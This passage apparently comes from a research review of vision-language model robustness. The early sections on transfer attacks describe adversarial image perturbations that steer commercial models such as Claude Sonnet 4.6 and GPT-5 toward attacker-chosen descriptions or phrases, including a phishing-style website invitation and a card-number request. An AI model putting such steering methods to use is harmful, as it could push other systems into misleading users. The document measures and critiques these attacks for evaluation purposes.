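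An attack success rate is only a lower limit on how often a model can be fooled. Six earlier methods succeeded against Seed 2.0 on between 0% and 23.4% of images, which made it look far more robust than its competitors, but the new method reached 49.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed similarly robust in the tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, where no earlier method exceeded 20%, but their own method succeeded on 64% without querying the model.

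Results for the same method can also differ widely between laboratories. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 42.8% of images in tests by Nie and colleagues and 42.5% in tests by Jia and colleagues, but only 9% in tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the most lenient threshold for success, so the threshold cannot explain their lower figure. The three groups used different sets of surrogate encoders, which may explain some of the gap.

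Researchers who propose a new method usually run the older methods themselves for comparison, and they have less reason to make the older ones perform as well as possible. When Wang and colleagues ran many transfer methods for image classifiers under equal conditions, some failed to beat established methods. They concluded that some earlier studies may have made unfair comparisons.

Success rates also depend on the choice of images. Jia and colleagues had an average success rate of 75.0% on six commercial models with 1,000 image pairs, but 85.5% with 100 pairs. The 100 pairs were probably easier, since two methods by other researchers also did about ten points better on them. Jia and colleagues had tuned their method on 100 pairs, but that would not explain the other methods' higher scores. A gap of a few points between two studies with 100 images each means little.

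### Larger budgets give higher rates

The success rates on commercial models quoted so far all come from tests at 16/255, a budget at which viewers in one earlier experiment recognised 42% of the altered images. Nie and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on six commercial models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did the same with a version of their method that queries the tested model 121 times per image to find which parts of the picture matter most. They counted any similarity score of at least 0.3 as a success, so the table shows how success changes with the budget but doesn't show which method is better.

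| Budget | Nie and colleagues, average of six models | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Not tested | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 47.7% | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 12/255 | 67.3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 16/255 | 81.4% | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The perturbation budget can reverse the conclusion about a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks robust at 8/255 and vulnerable at 16/255 when tested with the method of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. But Nie and colleagues succeeded on 40% of images against the same model at 8/255, under a stricter threshold, so its apparent robustness at that budget was partly due to a weak test.

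The averages at 8/255 and 12/255 are less certain than the one at 16/255. The rates for individual models at these two budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests Nie and colleagues used about 100 images instead of 1,000. If those images happened to be easy, the true averages could be several points lower.

The fall in success at small budgets may be due more to the attacker's limited access than to the models' robustness. Schlarmann and Hein needed only 1/255 when they had the model's parameters, although the models they attacked are now old. A small budget makes it harder to find a perturbation that works on unfamiliar models. Better transfer methods have already raised success rates at 8/255. In tests by Nie and colleagues, M-Attack averaged 12.2% at that budget, while their own method averaged 47.7%.

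For now, the evidence that outsiders can usually steer commercial models is strongest where the changes are easiest to see. Nie and colleagues compare how visible different attacks are by the average size of the pixel changes, which is only a rough guide to what people notice. The models sometimes detected the alteration. Seed 2.0 described one altered image as distorted and glitched, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite called another a surreal composite, but both still mentioned objects from the target image.

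### Changing an answer and choosing its content

Liu and Lao measured separately whether perturbations made a model answer wrongly and whether they made it produce text chosen by an attacker. They chose seven phrases, including an invitation to visit a website and a request for a card number, and tried to make four small open models produce them. They added perturbations of up to 16/255 to seven photographs and screenshots, and asked ordinary questions such as "Describe this image". This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one for the clean image and one for the altered image.

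A text-comparison program found that the two answers differed clearly in 66.4% of pairs. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the change as substantial or complete in 46.6%. But it found at least a trace of the chosen content in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the chosen phrase itself in two.

None of the four models had a disruption rate close to 66.4%. BLIP-2 gave essentially the same answer to the clean and altered images in all 2,205 of its pairs, while the other three models gave different answers in 98.6% to 100% of theirs. The program also counts harmless rewording as disruption. It flagged every pair for Qwen2-VL-2B, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%.

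When the chosen content appeared, it often suited the image. The chosen web address appeared in answers about a screenshot of computer code, which one model mistook for a web browser. For a scanned shipping bill, a model invented an account number and a bank name instead of producing the phrase about a card number, and the judge counted this as a partial success.

The distinction is sound, but the 0.756% figure does not establish a limit on what attackers can achieve. Liu and Lao used AnyAttack to transfer their perturbations onto ordinary pictures, and they suspect that this step erased much of the chosen content. AnyAttack succeeded on about 2% of images in tests by Nie and colleagues. Schlarmann and Hein had already made models produce chosen web addresses in 2023, with white-box access. Liu and Lao describe the labels they used to check their judge as human, but the labels came from another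 language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models' agreement shows that they apply the criteria similarly, but both could be wrong.

The targeted successes of Nie and colleagues fall between disrupting a model's answer and controlling its exact words. An attack that makes a model describe an ostrich as people on an elephant must control the subject of the answer, but not its exact wording. A success rate of about 80% for steering the subject is therefore compatible with a much lower rate for producing a particular sentence.

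### What the judge counts as success

A judge model scores the similarity of two descriptions, and steering counts as successful if the score meets a threshold of 0.5. Nie and colleagues publish their instructions to the judge but not the model's name. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means that the descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or lack some details, while a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that they share only a general theme. The threshold therefore corresponds roughly to "the same main subject", a reasonable standard for a test that tries to replace one scene with another.

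Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show how much the threshold matters. Only the score required for success changes between the columns of this table, while the altered images and the models' descriptions stay the same.

| Model | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

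Each target image also had three keywords. GPT-5's descriptions contained or implied at least one of them for 91% of the altered images, but all three for only 22%.

Human annotators broadly agreed with the judge at its most lenient threshold, 0.3. Three annotators, who did not see the judge's decisions, checked 300 descriptions from the version of the method that does not query the tested model. They accepted 77.7% as matching the target, the judge accepted 79.3%, and the two verdicts agreed in 93.7% of cases. This supports using the judge to measure loose resemblance. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not repeat the check at higher thresholds, so it provides less support for the scores that separate a loose match from a close one.

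Success on each model varied by no more than three percentage points across four wordings of the request for a description.

An answer can receive a high similarity score and still mention the original content. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a boat on top. Under its instructions, the judge gives a high score even if one description contains extra information, so the attack can count as a success although the answer mentions a boat. The answer is wrong about what the photograph shows, but an attacker who needed the model to overlook the boat would still have failed.

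## Tests with blur, noise, weather and resizing

The designers of a corruption benchmark choose a list of degradations such as blur, noise and fog, set the strength of each, and apply them to the test images without using any model. Every model then answers the same questions about the same degraded images. The attacks on commercial models, by contrast, all depended on a search for pixel changes that would cause an error.

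### From ImageNet-C to vision-language models

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard design in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and wrote programs to apply 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Most of these have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and motion blur comes from a fast-moving camera. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 altered versions of each photograph.

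The quantity of interest is average-case accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big].$$

Here *c* is a corruption drawn from a set *C*, ideally as often as it occurs in the real world, *f* is the classifier, and *y* is the correct label for image *x*. In practice ImageNet-C gives all 15 types equal weight. For each type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

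$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error stops corruptions that are hard for all classifiers, such as fog, from dominating the average. But a classifier can also improve its corruption error by making fewer mistakes on clean images. ResNet-50, a later classifier, improved on AlexNet with an average corruption error of 76.7%, but its error on clean images was also lower, at 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean errors to count only those that corruption added, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

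*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applied the design to models that take both images and text. It compared 11 ways of adapting a pre-trained model to new tasks, such as retraining all its parameters or adding a few small layers. The visual tests used 19 corruptions at five severities, plus a completely white image, for 96 conditions in all. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, lowered performance the most.

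When given a white image instead of the original, the adapted models kept more than half of their clean accuracy on three benchmarks that pair images with questions or statements, which suggests that some questions depend little on the picture. A model that guesses "red" because most buses in its training data were red would answer the same way if the photograph were blurred. A small drop in accuracy under corruption is therefore weak evidence of robust vision unless the tester also knows how accurate the model is without the image.

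### What VLM-RobustBench found

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is a much broader test and has two versions. The March 2026 preprint covers 11 open models from four families. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The detailed figures below come from the preprint, whose averages cover the nine models that answer directly and exclude the two that reason before answering.

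Of the benchmark's 49 transformations, 42 come in low, mid and high strengths, and seven, such as conversion to greyscale, are either on or off, giving 133 settings in total. Saxena and colleagues applied each setting to a fifth of the questions in two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMBench, where most answers depend on what the picture shows, and MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten options each. They left the wording of the questions unchanged.

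The table gives the average loss of accuracy on MMBench for the three directly answering Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points.

| Transformation | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlargement by 1.5, 3 and 6 times) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion (local stretching and squeezing) | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
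| Glass blur (a view through frosted glass) | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| JPEG compression (quality 80, 50 and 20) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Upsampling at the high setting was the most harmful of the 133 settings for every model on MMBench, lowering scores by between 26.3 points (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 33.9 points (Molmo2-8B). Strong elastic distortion lowered scores by 23 to 29 points. Heavy JPEG compression, which leaves obvious blocks in a picture, barely lowered them. Of the 58 losses of more than ten points on MMBench across the nine models and 133 settings, 38 came from transformations that resample the image or bend its geometry. The ICML version of *VLM-RobustBench* reports the same pattern for its larger set of models, with losses of up to 34 points.

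Low-severity glass blur lowered the nine models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered it by 1.6. The second figure may be too low, because a breakdown by family gives a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, which would leave an average loss of only 0.4 for the other six. But darkening turned a right answer into a wrong one on only about 4% of questions across the nine models, so the average loss cannot have been much above 4 points, about half the loss from glass blur.

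Saxena and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from how image encoders cut a picture into patches. Blocks and darkening leave edges in place, but stretching or scrambling moves them within and between patches, so the features no longer match what the encoder learned. This explanation fits the ranking of the transformations, but other differences between them could produce the same ranking. The researchers did not test the explanation, for instance by comparing encoders with different patch sizes.

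### How much of the benefit of seeing the image is lost

A drop of ten points means one thing for a model that relies on the image and another for a model that would do nearly as well without it. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every model with the image removed and defined its visual gain as

$$\mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}.$$

The relative corruption error expresses a loss of accuracy as a share of that gain:

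$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{VG}} \times 100\%.$$

On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88.4% of the questions correctly with clean images. Its visual gain was 48.2 points, so it must have scored 40.2% without images. High upsampling lowered its accuracy by 26.3 points, to 62.1%. The relative corruption error is 26.3 / 48.2, or about 55%, so enlarging the images removed more than half of the benefit the model got from seeing them. An error of 100% would mean the model did no better than without images.

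The measure becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain was only 7.1 points and its largest loss was 7.4, giving an error above 100%, which means the model did worse with the corrupted image than with no image. Saxena and colleagues call such corruptions "truly adversarial", but the loss exceeds the gain by only 0.3 points. They describe a sample of 532 questions, yet the model's clean accuracy of 31.5% isn't a possible score on 532 questions, and all nine models' accuracies fit a sample of 324. On 324 questions, the gain is 23 questions and the loss is 24, a difference of one question.

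The same model had an average relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, meaning that on average it scored higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. The difference is about half a point of accuracy, or fewer than two questions. All 133 settings are compared with the same single clean run, so one or two unlucky answers in that run would make most corruptions look beneficial.

With clean images, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on MMMU-Pro and the version that answers directly scored 35.2%. Under the setting that lowered its score most, each version scored between 26% and 27%. The reasoning version therefore lost far more points and almost all of its advantage, which suggests that the advantage depended on a clear image. On MMBench, where both versions began at about 90%, their largest losses were nearly equal.

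### Does a mild-looking change do little harm?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a corruption looks to people only weakly predicts how difficult it is for a model. Their evidence supports this better for comparisons between types of corruption than within one type. On average, harm rose with severity, and the relative corruption error on MMBench was 1.6% at low settings, 4.0% at mid and 9.7% at high. The rank correlation between severity and loss, which is 1 if the loss rises with every step, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

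Losses did not rise steadily for 30% of the model-corruption pairs on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these reversals may be due to chance. At the low setting, four in five pairs on MMBench lost no more than one point. With losses that small, a few questions can determine whether the low or the mid setting looks worse.

Glass blur is the exception, because for most models the low setting did the most harm. The way the settings are defined may explain this. Glass blur normally swaps nearby pixels at random and smooths the picture, but the published settings raise only the smoothing from one level to the next. If the amount of swapping stays the same, the scrambled pixels are most visible at the low setting and partly hidden by the smoothing at the high one. The severity labels would then be in the wrong order for glass blur, which would mostly explain the result.

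The labels don't show whether low glass blur is less visible than strong darkening, because the levels rank strength within each type of corruption and don't share a scale of visibility across types. A fair comparison would need viewers to rate both pictures. The labels are still a poor guide to which settings can be skipped, since a tester who skipped every setting labelled "low" would have missed an 8-point loss.

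The losses from upsampling are also hard to interpret, because the list of settings gives only the enlargement factor and not whether the program crops the enlarged picture back to its original dimensions. Enlarging a photograph sixfold in each dimension by interpolation removes nothing, so without cropping a person could answer the same questions as before, and a 30-point loss would indicate a serious defect in how models handle image size. With cropping, only a thirty-sixth of the scene would remain, and nobody could answer many of the questions. Elastic distortion has a milder version of this problem, since strong stretching can make small print illegible to people too. Accuracy scores from human viewers on the same pictures would show how much of each loss is due to the models rather than to missing or illegible content.

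### When the correct answer changes too

The seven on-or-off transformations include two of the most harmful changes on MMBench. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it from left to right by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues treat these as trivial operations that a robust model should withstand.

Some image changes alter the correct answer to many questions. Inverting the colours turns a red bus cyan, so a model that correctly answers "cyan" is marked wrong if it is scored against the original answer. Mirroring the image moves a car from the left of the bus to the right, and turning the image upside down swaps above and below. These variations are answer-changing for questions about colour or position and answer-preserving for a question such as "How many buses are there?"

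Solarization, which inverts only the brightest parts of an image, can turn a white car black. At the low setting it caused a 5.6-point loss, one of two examples that Saxena and colleagues give of mild changes doing surprising harm. Part of that loss may come from answers that correctly describe the altered colours. Questions about "image style" had the largest average loss across all settings, at 5.3 points, but a photograph reduced to a few flat tones may really have a different style.

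It is unknown how many of the 10.3 lost points are genuine errors. Some must come from models failing to recognise ordinary things in an unusual position, such as a dog in an upside-down photograph. Removing questions about colour, position and style, or having people answer the transformed questions afresh, would separate these errors from cases where the transformation changed the correct answer.

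### When a mild corruption raises accuracy

Many benchmark questions get the same answer however badly the image is damaged, so they don't help measure robustness. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, tried to remove them. They began with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and ran three small models on corrupted versions of each. They kept 849 questions for which the models' answers varied a lot, also favouring a variety of subjects. The resulting benchmark, BENCH-C, applies 19 corruptions at five severities to each question's image, giving 80,655 test items.

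Thirteen open models lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points on average. Blur and elastic distortion did the most harm, while JPEG compression and changes in brightness did little. These results agree with those of Saxena and colleagues on different models and questions. Because of how Sui and colleagues selected the questions, these losses can't be used to estimate how often the models fail on ordinary pictures.

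The more accurate models tended to lose more percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most, falling from 66.7% to 55.2%, but was still the most accurate of the 13 models on corrupted images. Emu3-Chat lost 4.1 points, but it started at 35.2%. A weak model has fewer correct answers to lose, so a small drop isn't a reason to prefer it.

At the lowest severity, accuracy rose in 28 of the 247 combinations of model and corruption. With light elastic distortion, for instance, Falcon2-VLM correctly answered 69 questions that it had got wrong before, but missed 66 that it had got right. These 135 changes produced a net gain of only three questions, or 0.4 points. In the combination with the largest gain, 40 answers changed from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five, so the gains are not good evidence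 that mild corruption helps.

Sui and colleagues looked beneath these changes at the probability that a model assigns to each option. Their Robustness Alignment Score, or RAS, combines two quantities. The first is uncertainty, *S*, the entropy of the option probabilities, scaled so that it is 0 when the model puts everything on one option and 1 when all options are equally likely. The second, *C*, is the gap between the probability of the chosen option and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With Δ for the change from the clean image to the corrupted one, and [*z*]<sub>+</sub> for *z* when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the score is

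$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+ .$$

The first term is negative when the model's confidence fits the outcome less well than before. The second adds a penalty if the model has also become more certain, and the third adds a penalty if the fit improves but the model becomes less certain.

Suppose a model answers two questions, each with four options. On the first, it chooses the right answer both times, with a probability of 90% for the clean image and 60% for the corrupted one. *C* rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and *S* also rises, so the RAS is −0.3. On the second, it chooses a wrong answer for the clean image and the right answer for the corrupted one, each with a probability of 40% and the remaining 60% spread evenly over the other three options. *C* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and *S* stays the same, so the RAS is −0.2. Corruption doubles the model's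 accuracy, from one right answer to two, but the average RAS is −0.25.

All 28 gains in accuracy came with a negative average RAS. Sui and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' predictions had become less stable even where accuracy improved. The models also rank differently by RAS than by accuracy loss. Falcon2-VLM lost the least accuracy but comes third by RAS, behind mPLUG-Owl3 and Emu3-Chat.

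In the first question in the example, the right answer has lost much of its probability, which is a real loss that accuracy misses. The second question shows a flaw in the score. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one at the same level of confidence would normally count as an improvement, but the RAS counts it as damage whenever that confidence is below 50%. The score also penalises justified doubt. A model that is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure has an average *C* of 0.18. If a blurred image makes it 60% sure and it is then right 60% of the time, its confidence is as trustworthy as before, but its average *C* has risen to 0.48. A negative RAS therefore shows that the probabilities have moved away from confident, correct answers, but not that the model's confidence has become less trustworthy.

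Option probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so in those cases Sui and colleagues ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the replies, and use the frequency of each answer instead. They could compare the two methods on Qwen3-VL-Plus for one type of corruption, and the scores were −0.036 and −0.037. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.6 points on a sample of 100 questions, and its RAS was −0.106.

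### What an average over corruptions leaves out

On average, Molmo2-8B looks like one of the more robust of the nine models in VLM-RobustBench, but it also had the largest loss in a single setting. It lost about 2 points per setting on MMBench, while InternVL3.5-4B lost about 3.5. Their largest losses were 33.9 and 30.5 points, respectively. Molmo2-8B lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in six of the 133 settings, so its average understates the loss for a user whose images are all affected by one of those six.

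The corruption error from ImageNet-C is an even weaker measure of robustness when most corruption settings do little harm. Saxena and colleagues computed it with Gemma-3-12B as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B scored best on MMBench, with 62.9% as many errors as Gemma on corrupted images, but it already made only 63% as many on clean images. The two percentages are within a few points of each other for most of the models, so this ranking is close to a ranking by accuracy on clean images.

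Reporting accuracy under the most harmful setting is better, but it can overstate worst-case accuracy because different settings cause errors on different questions. Qwen3-VL-4B's worst-case accuracy over all 133 settings is at most the 62.1% it scored under the most harmful one, and probably lower. Average accuracy can also stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as tests with small shifts and rewordings show more directly.

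Weighting the corruptions equally is also a choice. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness with real-world frequencies in mind, but neither they nor later benchmarks measured how often each corruption reaches a system in use. Phones and websites constantly compress photographs, while people rarely solarize a picture before asking a question about it. Fog drawn onto a finished photograph only roughly reproduces the physical conditions a robot faces. For a service that compresses every upload to JPEG quality 20, the relevant loss for the Qwen3-VL models is 0.3 points, but it would be 28.7 points if a software fault instead applied the benchmark's strongest upsampling to every image.

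## Tests with everyday changes to images and questions

Moving a picture a few pixels sideways can change which questions a vision-language model gets right while barely changing its overall accuracy. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, about 3,500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark SEED-Bench and shifted each picture in eight ways. The shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. These changes made up nearly 5% of the 27,944 answers, but accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%.

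Researchers measure such changes with the flip rate, the share of altered inputs that get a different answer from the original. For *N* questions with *M* answer-preserving variations each, the flip rate *F* and the share *V* of questions with at least one flip are

$$F = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_{ij}) \ne f(x_i)\big], \qquad V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_{ij}) \ne f(x_i)\big].$$

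Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the original input, *x*<sub>ij</sub> its *j*-th variation, *f* the model's answer, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Neither formula uses the correct answer, so a tester can compute both on unlabelled photographs. As with worst-case accuracy, two values of *V* are comparable only if they come from the same set of changes.

### Shifts, tilts and rewordings

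*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* reports flip rates for 27 changes to each picture. Eight shift the picture sideways by up to 16 pixels, and the columns that leave one edge reappear at the other. Eight more add a border or trim the edges by up to 16 pixels. Three shrink the picture to nine-tenths of its size, two rotate it by 30 degrees, and six put a short text across it. The questions come from NaturalBench, where every question has two photographs with different answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the picture. Wani and colleagues used similar changes on SEED-Bench, and the last row of the table gives their results.

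| Model | Shifts: flip rate | Shifts: questions with a flip | Rotation: flip rate | Rotation: questions with a flip | All changes: questions with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 16% | 27% | 36% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 12% | 21% | 32% |
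| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (SEED-Bench) | 6% | 17% | 12% | 17% | 38% |

The last column includes pictures with added text. Adding text alone flipped at least one answer on 92% of the questions GPT-4o was asked. Under the other changes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had flip rates of 6% to 8%, no better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two commercial models answered only the first 560 questions, and newer models have since replaced both.

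LLaVA-1.5's low figures may be partly due to how it resizes images. The researchers limited every image to 1,024 pixels, and LLaVA-1.5 then reduces it to 336, so a 16-pixel shift may be about five pixels when it reaches the encoder. The same test can therefore shift the input by different amounts for different models.

Flips cluster on certain questions. If each of the 27 changes had an independent 7% chance of flipping Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, 86% of questions would have had at least one flip, but only 36% did. Flips are common on counting questions. On SEED-Bench, shifts changed at least one answer on 31% of questions about the number of objects, but on only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

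In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. Shifting the image by two pixels changed the answer to "no", and so did rewording the question. The probability of each answer changed a lot between shifts, so the different answers were not due to small changes around 50%.

To test the effect of wording, the language model Qwen3-8B was used to write ten rewordings of each question and translate it into 11 languages, adding a request to answer in English. At least one rewording changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer on 33% of questions, and at least one translation did so on 39%. Some of these answers may have changed because the rewording or translation altered the question's meaning.

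Rotation has a similar problem, since tilting an image can change the right answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" The researchers used another language model to separate questions that depend on orientation from those that do not. When they tested rotations across the full 360 degrees, answers to orientation-dependent questions changed more often, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

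A stable answer is more likely to be right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Its accuracy was 91% on the 43% of questions where no visual change, rewording or translation altered its answer, and about 69% on the rest. The stability of small models also helped predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. A simple classifier, trained on three-quarters of the questions, identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers with 92% precision. Using Gemini's own confidence instead identified 21% at the same precision. Still, 9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stable answers were wrong, and a flip rate cannot detect those errors.

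### Moving an object within the picture

*V²R-Bench* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied an object's position, size, orientation and surroundings, whereas shifting a whole picture keeps its contents in the same arrangement. It produced 428,000 pictures and tested 21 models. The basic tasks were to name an object and to say which way an arrow points.

Fan and colleagues did not report flip rates. Their consistency score subtracts from 1 the standard deviation of a model's results across the variations:

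$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\big(M(x_v)-\overline{M}\big)^2}.$$

Here *M*(*x*<sub>v</sub>) is the model's result on variation *v*, between 0 and 1, and *M̄* is its average over the *N* variations. The standard deviation of values between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so the consistency score is always at least 50%. A model that fails on every variation scores 100%. Phi-3-Vision named only 1.8% of objects correctly across orientations, but its consistency score was 100%.

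Accuracy is more informative here. GPT-4o scored highest of the 21 models at naming objects in different positions, at 31.5%, and 17 models scored below 10%. Scores this low suggest that the task or its marking was unusually strict, so differences between conditions deserve more weight than the absolute scores.

Several models did better near the edges of a picture than in the middle. InternVL correctly read the direction of 30.3% of arrows near the edges and 21.6% in the middle. LLaVA's accuracy fell as objects shrank to 1% of the picture's area, then levelled off. An object of that size is about 34 pixels across in a picture reduced to 336 pixels across.

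To find where information about direction gets lost, Fan and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read it from a model's features. With LLaVA-1.5, a probe was right 82.6% of the time on features from the image encoder, but only 11.7% after the connecting layer. A simple classifier can no longer find the direction after that layer, though the language model might still recover it in a more complicated way. With Qwen2-VL, the probe was right 100% of the time before and after the connecting layer.

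Fan and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the design of models that join a separate encoder to a language model. They found that training on more varied images brought only limited gains. But Qwen2-VL named the right direction for only about 40% of arrows in varying positions, even though a probe could recover the direction perfectly from the model's features. A model can therefore answer incorrectly even when the visual information reaches its language model.

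### Larger models are not reliably more stable

Wani and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families. All the figures below come from SEED-Bench, and the flips include those caused by added text.

| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Questions with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
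| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the most stable model in the table, is also the least accurate. Its 33.0% accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model that often picks the same letter regardless of the picture would have few flips. Added text may also explain part of the increase in flip rate with model size. The flip rate for text alone rose from 20% in the smaller Gemma model to 32% in the larger one, which may be better at reading and following text.

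In other comparisons, larger models were more stable. On NaturalBench, 36% of questions were unstable for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 52% for the 3-billion version. Fan and colleagues found higher consistency in larger models of the same design. For Llama 3.2, consistency in naming objects across positions was 92.5% with 11 billion parameters and 97.5% with 90 billion.

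Wani and colleagues describe the lack of improvement with size as a structural property of current models, but this mixed evidence does not support so strong a claim. Their Qwen3-VL results rise and then fall as the models get larger. The largest model they tried, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored only 44.1% on the original pictures. They suspect that their method of reading off each option's probability caused the low score, and they do not rely on that result. A buyer who wants steady answers still has no good reason to assume that a larger model will give them.

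### How an answer stays fixed while the features move

The probabilities that a model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question can change a lot before another option takes the lead. Wani and colleagues track this with the margin, the gap in log-probability between the chosen option *o*\* and its closest rival:

$$\text{margin}(x) = \log P(o^* \mid x) - \max_{o \ne o^*} \log P(o \mid x).$$

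Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 70% and "green" 20% for the bus photograph, then 45% and 40% after the photograph is tilted. It answers "red" both times, so this doesn't count as a flip. But the margin, the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, has fallen from 1.25 to 0.12, so a slightly stronger tilt might change the answer.

Changes to a picture can also move a model's internal features. Wani and colleagues compared features from the last layer of Qwen3-VL-2B's language model before and after each change, and measured the difference against the average distance between unrelated pictures. Shifts moved the features by 4% of that distance, rotations by 9% and added text by 78%. They conclude that text can move a picture's features towards those of unrelated pictures even when the answer stays the same.

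The 78% probably overstates the effect. It comes from features averaged over the words of a freely written answer, so a change in wording also moves them. Features taken just before the model begins to answer avoid this problem. Their cosine similarity to the original features, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.99 for shifts, 0.96 for rotations and 0.87 for added text. These averages include both cases where the answer changed and cases where it stayed the same. The order of the three kinds of change seems reliable, but shifts and moderate rotations usually move the features only a little.

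A model that can identify a tilted photograph has to represent the tilt somewhere, so movement in its features is not a fault in itself. The movement matters if it accompanies errors. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* compares hundreds of pairs of changes, each pair made to the same input, where one change flipped the answer and the other did not. On average, the changes that flipped the answer moved the features further. For visual changes, however, the difference shrank in the last layers, where one might expect it to be largest.

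### What answer-changing variations can detect

A model that answers "left" to every question has a flip rate of zero. When the variations preserve the correct answer, testers need to check accuracy as well as flip rate to distinguish this model from one that understands every picture. Even then, a model may repeat a correct answer only because it has a bias toward that answer.

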